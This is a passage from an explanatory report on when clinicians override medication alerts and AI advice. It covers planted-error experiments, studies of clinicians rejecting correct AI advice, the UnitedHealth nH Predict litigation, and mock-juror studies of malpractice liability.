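A very high override rate can reflect a badly designed alert. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where every alert was a soft stop. Doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts over two and a half years. Almost 80% of the alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several just by combining tablets of different strengths to make one dose of warfarin.

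Two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. The sample included rare types of alert about as often as common ones. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to roughly 87%, although this estimate depends heavily on only 37 duplicate-drug alerts. Even at 87%, more than 500,000 overrides would have been inappropriate. The worst results were for new drug allergies, where the pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. An override rate of 95% can therefore consist mostly of sensible decisions and still include many dangerous ones.

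Alerts can help even when clinicians are free to ignore them. AHRQ's rapid review *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* found moderately strong evidence that medication software reduces errors and weaker evidence that it prevents harm from drugs. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Those 58 included all four studies that tested only passive alerts, which require no response. But most of the 69 studies had weak methods, and none of the four passive-alert studies was randomised.

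### Between a click and a block

A hospital can make overriding harder without blocking the order, and the simplest way is to ask for a reason. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this in a separate trial at the same hospitals, reported in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alerts covered warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, another combination that can cause bleeding. The trial assigned 1,963 clinicians to either an alert that required a response or a commercial passive alert. The registry entry, as reproduced by Veeva, describes the required response as a "reason for override". Clinicians refrained from reordering the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones, so requiring a response brought no improvement.

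The Riyadh hospitals also required doctors to give a reason for each override, but most of the reasons were uninformative. For 38% of overrides, doctors picked the menu option stating that they had selected no reason, and for another 43% they picked "physician approved override". Of the 13,461 overrides with typed explanations, about two-thirds contained only meaningless characters, such as "Gjgfh". Requiring a reason therefore doesn't ensure that doctors write legible comments, which can reveal faulty alerts.

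A second signature is a stronger check because it brings in another person. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that a different Saudi health service introduced after a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed the same allergy alert and the patient was harmed. If a doctor orders a drug that has previously caused the patient a severe reaction, another prescriber must now approve the order before it can proceed. Approval automatically adds an order for an emergency kit to treat anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction.

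The designers applied the rule only to the exact ingredient that caused the earlier reaction, not to related drugs. A broader rule would have kept some patients with penicillin allergies from antibiotics they could probably take safely, and pushed doctors towards worse alternatives. The team planned to monitor the system for two years and had not reported results when it published the design. Another signature will help only if the person signing considers the case, and the original error is a reason for caution because the pharmacist and the nurse were already extra checks and both let the order through.

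Broader evidence suggests that hard stops often change behaviour but also lead people to evade them. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* covers a Yale review of 32 articles. Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and three favoured hard stops. None compared their rates of adverse events, which is the question the Pennsylvania trial raised. In one study, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy form because of its hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to avoid triggering the block. A doctor in a hurry could have got past the Pennsylvania alert in the same way, by typing in pneumonia prevention for a patient who didn't need it, which would have left a false reason in the patient's record.

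An emergency bypass lets the clinician proceed at once and answer questions afterwards. The Pennsylvania hospitals' usual arrangement works similarly, because the pharmacist makes the call, so the doctor doesn't have to remember to. The difference matters most when someone forgets to call. Under the block, the patient then goes without the drug, while under the usual arrangement the patient may get a dangerous combination. Which failure is worse depends on the drug. For a patient with Pneumocystis pneumonia, going without the antibiotic is usually worse, because doctors can monitor its interaction with warfarin. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

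## Experiments on whether clinicians override the right advice

Overriding protects patients only if clinicians can tell bad advice from good. Hospitals struggle to check this because nobody knows at the time whether the clinician or the AI is right, and often nobody finds out later. Researchers therefore use cases with known answers, and many also plant errors in the advice to count how many the clinicians catch.

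### Planted errors

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

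The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. For very experienced radiologists, they were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even this group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

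Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured how clinicians performed without AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. They read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an image-based explanation with each prediction, and the other 231 saw the prediction alone.

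The standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not offset the loss, even though they revealed the bias. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model used low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

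This casts doubt on the idea, which also appears in the FDA's guidance, that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can review the basis for it. But a highlighted patch on an image explains little, and other kinds of explanation might work better. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

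A language model's fluent explanations may make its errors harder to spot. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, despite the course and their freedom to ignore ChatGPT.

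In a June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of how accurate the advice was likely to be. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

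The improvement suggests that physicians sometimes fail to override wrong advice because they don't know when to check it more carefully. But the ratings averaged the judgments of three other language models, so the physicians still relied on AI to know when to doubt AI. An error that all the models shared would probably get a green light.

### Correct advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians also reject good advice. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists from 12 centres judged whether 96 videos of patients' gullets showed early cancer or precancerous changes, both with and without an AI system that highlights suspicious areas. Pathologists had confirmed the correct answer in every case from tissue samples.

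The study breaks down 1,034 decisions by whether the endoscopist was right without AI, whether the AI was right, and whether the endoscopist was right with its help. The endoscopists were right 710 times (68.7%) without AI and 770 times (74.5%) with its help. The AI was right 880 times (85.1%), so the endoscopists would have done better still by agreeing with it every time.

Roser and colleagues report that in 165 decisions, nearly 16% of the total, the endoscopist gave a wrong answer although the AI had given the right one. That is almost 19% of the decisions in which the AI was right. In 154 of the 165, the endoscopist had been wrong without AI and stayed wrong with it. In interviews afterwards, many endoscopists could give no specific reason for disregarding the AI and said its answer "did not feel right".

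Experience made little difference to these rates. When the AI was right, the four experts ended up wrong in 19.2% of decisions and the other 18 endoscopists in 18.6%. When the AI was wrong, the experts gave the right answer 33% of the time and the others 37%. Four experts are too few to show that expertise doesn't matter, but these results don't support letting only senior staff override the AI.

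Clinicians in other settings also often keep a wrong answer after seeing AI advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians using AI assistance corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses, depending on the physician. The endoscopists corrected 91 of 324, or 28%.

Nurses are largely missing from these experiments, although they often have the least authority to override AI advice. The pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026) is an exception. Its 68 participants were 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated how much they trusted it. Ten of the recommendations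 were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost ten points.

They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). They rejected wrong advice about three times as often as correct advice, so they could tell the difference to some extent. They also trusted wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway.

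The study has several weaknesses. Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants from a paid online panel and did not verify their professional credentials. Participants had only 45 seconds per case in one of the two sets of cases, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Nurses also don't usually make this kind of diagnosis, and the study was not meant to test whether they could.

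### What the measured rates imply

In the Barrett's study, the endoscopists' final answer differed from the AI's in 220 decisions. They were right in 55 of these, or a quarter, but overriding reduces errors only if it is right more than half the time. If they had always followed the AI, they would have made 154 errors. They made 264, of which 99 were AI errors that they failed to correct and 165 were errors that they introduced.

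To make fewer errors than the AI, the endoscopists had to reject less of its correct advice as well as catch its mistakes. Even if they had caught all 154 mistakes, their 165 wrong rejections would have left them with more errors than the AI made alone.

Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have led to correct assessments in around 16% more cases. That figure does not subtract the 55 decisions in which the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong, so the net gain would have been 110 decisions, or 10.6%.

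The same calculation works for the mammogram and nursing experiments. In this table, the second column is also the error rate clinicians would have had if they had followed all the advice. The last column shows how often the advice would have to be wrong for overriding to help, if clinicians' rates of rejecting right and wrong advice stayed the same.

| Experiment and participants | Advice that was wrong | Clinicians' errors with advice | Overriding helps above |
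|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett's videos, all endoscopists | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| Mammograms, least experienced | 30% | 38% | 51% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| Written cases, mostly nurses | 52% | 34% | 25% |

Overriding clearly helped only in the nursing study, where more than half the advice was wrong. With a tool that was wrong 10% of the time, the same rates of rejection would catch 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and introduce about 148 new ones. The rates would probably change, because participants who kept learning that the AI had been wrong had good reason to reject its advice freely, and might have rejected less from a more accurate tool. But to avoid introducing more errors than they caught, they would have needed to cut their rejections of correct advice by about two-thirds and still catch half the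 errors.

The Barrett's data also show one reason why clinicians are poor at checking AI advice. The cases that the AI got wrong tended to be hard for the endoscopists too. Without the AI's help, they were right 73% of the time on videos that it judged correctly, but only 45% of the time on videos that it got wrong. Seeing its wrong answer reduced the 45% to 36%.

### AI alone against clinicians with AI

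If an AI system performs better alone than with a clinician who can overrule it, a hospital needs a reason to give the clinician the final word. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and much-discussed example from a randomised trial. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

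Newer trials find that AI helps physicians, but a gap remains. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They later added a randomised study, run in April 2026, in which 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. An automated grader compared the plans with specialists' ratings of possible actions, giving more weight to actions that could prevent or cause severe harm.

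Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than leading models working alone on the same cases. Some made little use of it, and those who consulted it averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case. Physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. This suggests that the physicians had something to contribute that the model lacked, but they lost more by ignoring its suggestions than they gained from their own additions.

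*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google study by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (November 2026), reports a larger benefit. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their plans. The share of plans that followed clinical guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall and from 30.2% to 60.4% on specialist cases. Only 3% of plans got a worse grade after revision. In one case, a physician rightly rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test.

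Yet even the weakest of the seven Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested scored 71.6% on its own, on a larger set of scenarios from the same pool. The comparison is therefore inexact, but it fits the pattern in the other studies.

These results come from test cases, which differ from real care. Both recent studies graded written plans against detailed lists of recommended actions, which favours long answers. A language model can list every possible test, while a doctor considering a patient's time and money may order two now and leave the rest for the next visit, which a grader can mark as an omission. More than half of the Google scenarios also involved hospital or specialist care outside the usual work of a primary care physician. The physicians in that study revised their plans with AI, but no comparison group revised its plans without it, so some of the improvement may come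 from thinking again.

Higher scores on such plans do not guarantee healthier patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in working clinics where AI support improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. They also cite a study of real outpatient visits in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. Evidence of this kind is scarce. Strong and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning, of which four measured patients' clinical outcomes.

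The case for limiting discretion is therefore stronger for a narrow task with a checkable answer, such as classifying a video of Barrett's oesophagus, than for managing a patient's care as a whole. A hospital could also limit discretion for only some cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied the use of chest X-rays to diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The AI was more accurate on easier X-rays and physicians on difficult ones. Having the AI read every X-ray first and pass those it was unsure about to a physician worked better than using either alone.

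That strategy depends on the AI accurately estimating its own uncertainty. It also requires physicians to be better than the AI at the difficult cases, which the endoscopists in the Barrett's study were not. A hospital would need to test both conditions locally before taking the final decision away from clinicians.

### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments gave the clinician and the AI the same information, which removes the clinician's main advantage. If Adam Hart's patient had been a written case, the text would either have mentioned the dialysis catheter, so a model could have read about it, or left it out, so Hart couldn't have known about it. An endoscopist with a real patient can move the camera, look again and take a tissue sample. The experiments therefore probably understate the value of overriding, but they can't show by how much. Bedside information would also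 have to reassure clinicians when the AI was right, as well as expose its mistakes, because unnecessary rejections did most of the damage in the Barrett's study.

Another reply is that AI systems can get worse when patients or medical practice change. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested the Gemini models on 630 scenarios based on recently revised guidance. Without web search, the models followed the new guidance 70.9% of the time on average, and often gave the old recommendation instead. They also scored 11.1 percentage points lower on international versions of scenarios than on US versions. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested performed worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

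A doctor who knows that a guideline changed last month can reject outdated advice before the software is updated. This justifies keeping the override available, but not using it often. At the endoscopists' rates of rejection, overriding would still do more harm than good even if the AI's error rate doubled from 15% to 30%. Each clinician also sees too few cases to notice a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy, so a hospital needs to monitor the tool centrally as well.

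Averages can also hide rare but grave errors. In the study by Wu and colleagues, models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs to prevent another reaction. A physician who blocked that dose might prevent more harm than they would cause by needlessly rejecting several pieces of minor advice.

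In the Barrett's study, the endoscopists introduced three errors for every AI error they avoided, so overriding would prevent as much harm as it caused if following wrong advice were three times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That might be true if most of the errors they avoided were missed cancers. But rejecting a correct warning can also mean missing a cancer, and the published breakdown of decisions doesn't separate missed cancers from false alarms.

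The right to reject advice is also less useful when the AI fails to recommend something important. Such omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. A physician can add the missing step, but has to think of it first, and an incomplete answer can look complete.

The last reply is that a fault in widely used software can repeat the same error on the same kind of patient in hundreds of hospitals, while one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. Suppose a tool makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, all among the same group of 40 patients. Its error rate is 3% overall but 75% within that group, well above the break-even point in every row of the table. Overriding the tool would help those patients even if overriding was harmful on average.

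Someone still has to notice the pattern. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians advice from AI models with just this kind of fault, along with explanations that pointed to it, and the clinicians' accuracy fell. However, only a few clinicians need to notice. By rejecting the advice and reporting why, they can prompt an investigation that protects everyone else, if the hospital reads their reports.

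### The clinician as a safeguard

Regulators often rely on clinicians to catch AI errors. In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this is a flawed solution. They note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that it rests on the "fragile assumption" that people already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably correct complex software.

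Their example is an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor rejects it, they must document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient. If the AI was right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable.

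*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Lancet article, similarly argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to cursory approval.

The experiments support this criticism. In the Barrett's, mammogram and nursing studies, between half and four-fifths of the wrong advice led to a wrong decision. If a tool would be unsafe without clinicians' corrections, a regulator should not approve it on the assumption that clinicians will catch its errors.

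This is a reason not to rely on overrides, but it doesn't justify forbidding them. Even if doctors miss many of the software's errors, their overrides are worth keeping alongside other safeguards, as long as they rarely reject correct advice. The endocrinologist's dilemma even supports a protected right to override, since part of the problem is that overriding takes more work and carries more personal risk than accepting the software's advice. A hospital could reduce that imbalance by asking for the same justification whether the doctor accepts or rejects the flag.

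The criticism does expose a danger: if the law guarantees that clinicians can always override AI advice, developers can more easily blame them for following bad advice. A right to override would therefore need to come with a separate duty on developers and hospitals to show that following the tool's advice is acceptably safe, even counting the times it is wrong.

The Barrett's results challenge the right to override more directly, because they show clinicians doing harm by using their discretion. The challenge is strongest when a clinician rejects a proven tool on a narrow task and cannot explain why, and weaker when the clinician can name a fact that the tool did not have. In the first case, a hospital could reasonably require a second opinion or a tissue sample before an endoscopist dismisses a warning of cancer.

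Giving clinicians the authority to override AI also won't make them better at using it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a 2026 commentary that sets four conditions for human judgment to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A law can grant the authority and require software to allow overrides, but the hospital has to provide the training and time. Without them, clinicians may seldom use their right to override well.

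## Penalties for disagreeing and for agreeing: naviHealth's targets and mock juries

An employer can discipline clinicians for rejecting software's advice too often, and a patient who is harmed can sue them whether they followed the advice or rejected it. The dispute over naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation care for insurers, concerns discipline by the employer. Evidence about lawsuits by patients is more limited, and much of it comes from experiments with mock jurors.

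### How nH Predict estimated a stay

After leaving hospital, many older Americans go to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. If they have Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older people, their insurer decides how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans began using naviHealth for this work in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020. naviHealth became Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

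NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay. According to The Hospitalist's summary of a lawsuit against the company, the software takes the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, compares the patient with 6 million others, and estimates the ideal length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists further outputs, including how much function the patient may regain, the risk of a return to hospital and the help needed at home.

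Such an estimate describes what happened to similar patients. It can be right on average and still be wrong for someone whose wound heals slowly or who lives up three flights of stairs.

About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, work with the patients and facilities. Under the rules UnitedHealth describes, a coordinator who thinks the estimate is too short can approve more days but cannot deny them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who can refuse coverage.

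### A target of one per cent

In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that this freedom meant little in practice. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) says naviHealth told managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later narrowed the target to less than 1%. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* adds that the target applied whether or not Medicare's rules justified more days. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the reporters' own award entry, says employees were under pressure to match the projections almost exactly or lose their jobs. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physicians deferred to the algorithm.

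The evidence for these claims varies. STAT's reporters worked from confidential company documents, internal sources and court records, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. The 1% target appears in internal documents. Former employees reported the threat of dismissal, and they may have had grievances but were also in a position to know.

Under a target like this, a coordinator can still approve extra days for a particular patient, but only a few across the whole caseload. A hypothetical caseload of 50 patients with an average projected stay of 17 days has 850 projected days in total. One per cent of that is 8.5 days, so a single patient who needs nine more days uses up the whole allowance unless other patients leave earlier than projected.

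Chance makes the target even harder to meet. Suppose the projections are right on average, but individual patients' needs vary around them with a standard deviation of 10 days. If the coordinator gave every patient the days they needed, the average for the 50 patients would be within 1% of the projection only about one time in ten. Even if the company counted only overruns, the coordinator would miss the target about 45% of the time. A coordinator who gave patients the days they needed would need some 13,000 patients to come within 1% reliably. A 1% margin may be reasonable for a forecast covering a whole company, but one coordinator could meet it consistently only by adjusting decisions to match the projections.

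The coordinators were able to override the tool and formally had the authority to do so, but if STAT's account is right, they weren't protected from penalties for doing it. The target would also have made the evidence about the tool's accuracy unreliable, because a projection looks accurate when staff cut stays to match it.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. When the lawsuit began in November 2023, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The 2026 court filing states that only medical directors deny care, and that they do so after reviewing the individual patient and without relying on nH Predict. According to the filing, coordinators use the software to plan for discharge and help set review dates, but ultimately decide the schedule using their own clinical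 judgment. UnitedHealth also offered documents to show that it did not base medical directors' pay on how many requests they denied.

The target could have mattered even if all of this is true. A denial starts when a coordinator refers a case instead of approving it. If approving extra days puts a coordinator's job at risk, more cases will reach the physicians, and more denials may follow even if no physician looks at the projection. UnitedHealth argued in court that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care, but a length-of-stay target would discourage them from approving it.

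A physician's signature is weak evidence of independent judgment. The complaint in a separate case against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

### What the court has decided

The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, says that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

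In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. Both depend on the plan documents, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining issue is therefore whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would decide, not whether Lokken needed more care.

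UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions, but not its source code. The company also had to hand over performance, pay and disciplinary records going back to November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. Those records could show whether STAT's sources were right about discipline.

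The order did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage, leaving that question for later in the case. It does cite a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The software may have contributed, but UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

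The case was still at this stage in late 2026. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for a human review they did not get. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), the judge on 1 September allowed UnitedHealth to reply with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts decline to second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and told the parties to propose new deadlines. The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent all affected members and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial, but both dates may slip.

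The complaint's "90% error rate", often repeated as fact, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and Potter explains that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 denials untested. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. High reversal rates are also common across Medicare Advantage. By Potter's figures, patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals.

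### What a patient can sue over

Coordinators at an insurer worry mainly about their employer. Doctors and nurses at the bedside also have to consider negligence claims, and their legal risk depends on how the AI's advice turns out.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician followed it** | The patient got suitable care, and there is little to sue over. | The patient may be harmed. The clinician argues that relying on the tool was reasonable, and the patient argues that a competent clinician would have noticed the error. |
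| **Clinician rejected it** | The patient may be harmed, and the record contains a correct warning that the clinician dismissed. | The patient avoided harm. The clinician gets no legal credit and may have had to justify the decision. |

In principle, courts judge negligence by the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, sets out the English version. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. A 1997 case, *Bolitho*, adds that the opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor can therefore reject correct AI advice, or follow wrong advice, without being negligent.

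People who know how a case ended may judge it less evenly. Juries decide many of these cases in the United States, so researchers have tested how ordinary people react.

### Mock jurors

In an early experiment, published in 2021 as *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended a treatment and the patient was later harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, physicians got no similar benefit from rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

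The experiment predates widespread use of AI in clinics, and attitudes may have changed. A more recent experiment is closer to a real lawsuit. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to consider a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants) on a scan. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

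| What participants were told | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often it misses abnormalities | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and how often its findings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with using no AI, rejecting a correct AI finding raised the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in the brain case and 14 in the cancer case. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong lowered that share by only six and two points, differences small enough to be chance. A radiologist who saw these figures would have good reason to order another test whenever the AI flagged something, because needless tests rarely lead to lawsuits.

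That pressure can help or harm, depending on the tool. The endoscopists in the Barrett's study rejected too much correct advice, so a little fear of dismissing a warning might have improved their results. Most sepsis alerts are false, so the same fear would lead to a lot of unnecessary treatment.

In the brain case, the penalty for rejecting an AI finding disappeared when mock jurors learned how often the AI raised false alarms, but this information made little difference in the cancer case. The brain result suggests that a hospital can give its staff some protection by measuring how often its alerts are right. A nurse accused of ignoring a sepsis warning is in a better position if the hospital can show that six in seven such warnings are false.

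The experiments suggest that dismissing an AI warning looks bad to jurors, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often a doctor would lose in court. Participants read a short description alone and online, without expert witnesses, cross-examination or discussion with other jurors. They were asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, but a real patient must also prove that the failure caused the harm. More than half sided with the patient even when there was no AI, while doctors usually win real US malpractice trials. Most claims never reach a jury because the parties settle or the patient drops the case. In England, a judge decides instead of a jury.

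Court judgments on whether doctors were negligent to follow or reject software's advice would be more informative, but the best-known lawsuits over health care AI won't provide them. The UnitedHealth and Cigna cases, and a similar one against Humana that Potter describes, are about insurers that stopped or refused payment. Berz has to reason largely from older cases about ordinary treatment. In a 1999 case, the court was prepared to find it indefensible not to refer a patient for an available test when there was a small risk of serious harm. A patient's lawyer could make the same argument about an AI warning. Settlements are often confidential, so some claims may have been paid even though there are few judgments.

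### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians will be blamed for systems that other people designed. The term comes from the heat sink, a part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton declares being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest, since he runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, England.

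Their argument starts from National Health Service (NHS) guidance that a health professional must make the final decision. The clinician can accept the AI's recommendation or substitute another, but has no control over how the AI reached it. In their example, a system that recommends insulin for diabetes is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The doctor may not know this, and may start to doubt their own correct judgment because the system's recommendation differs.

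If the patient is harmed, the law makes the doctor the easiest person to sue. To win against the manufacturer, the patient has to identify and prove a defect, which takes expensive expertise when the product is an opaque algorithm. The UK's product liability law dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software sold without hardware. Courts assess a product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count, and producers can argue that nobody could have known of the defect at the time. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and because the employer is responsible for its employees' negligence, the patient can be confident that somebody will be able to pay.

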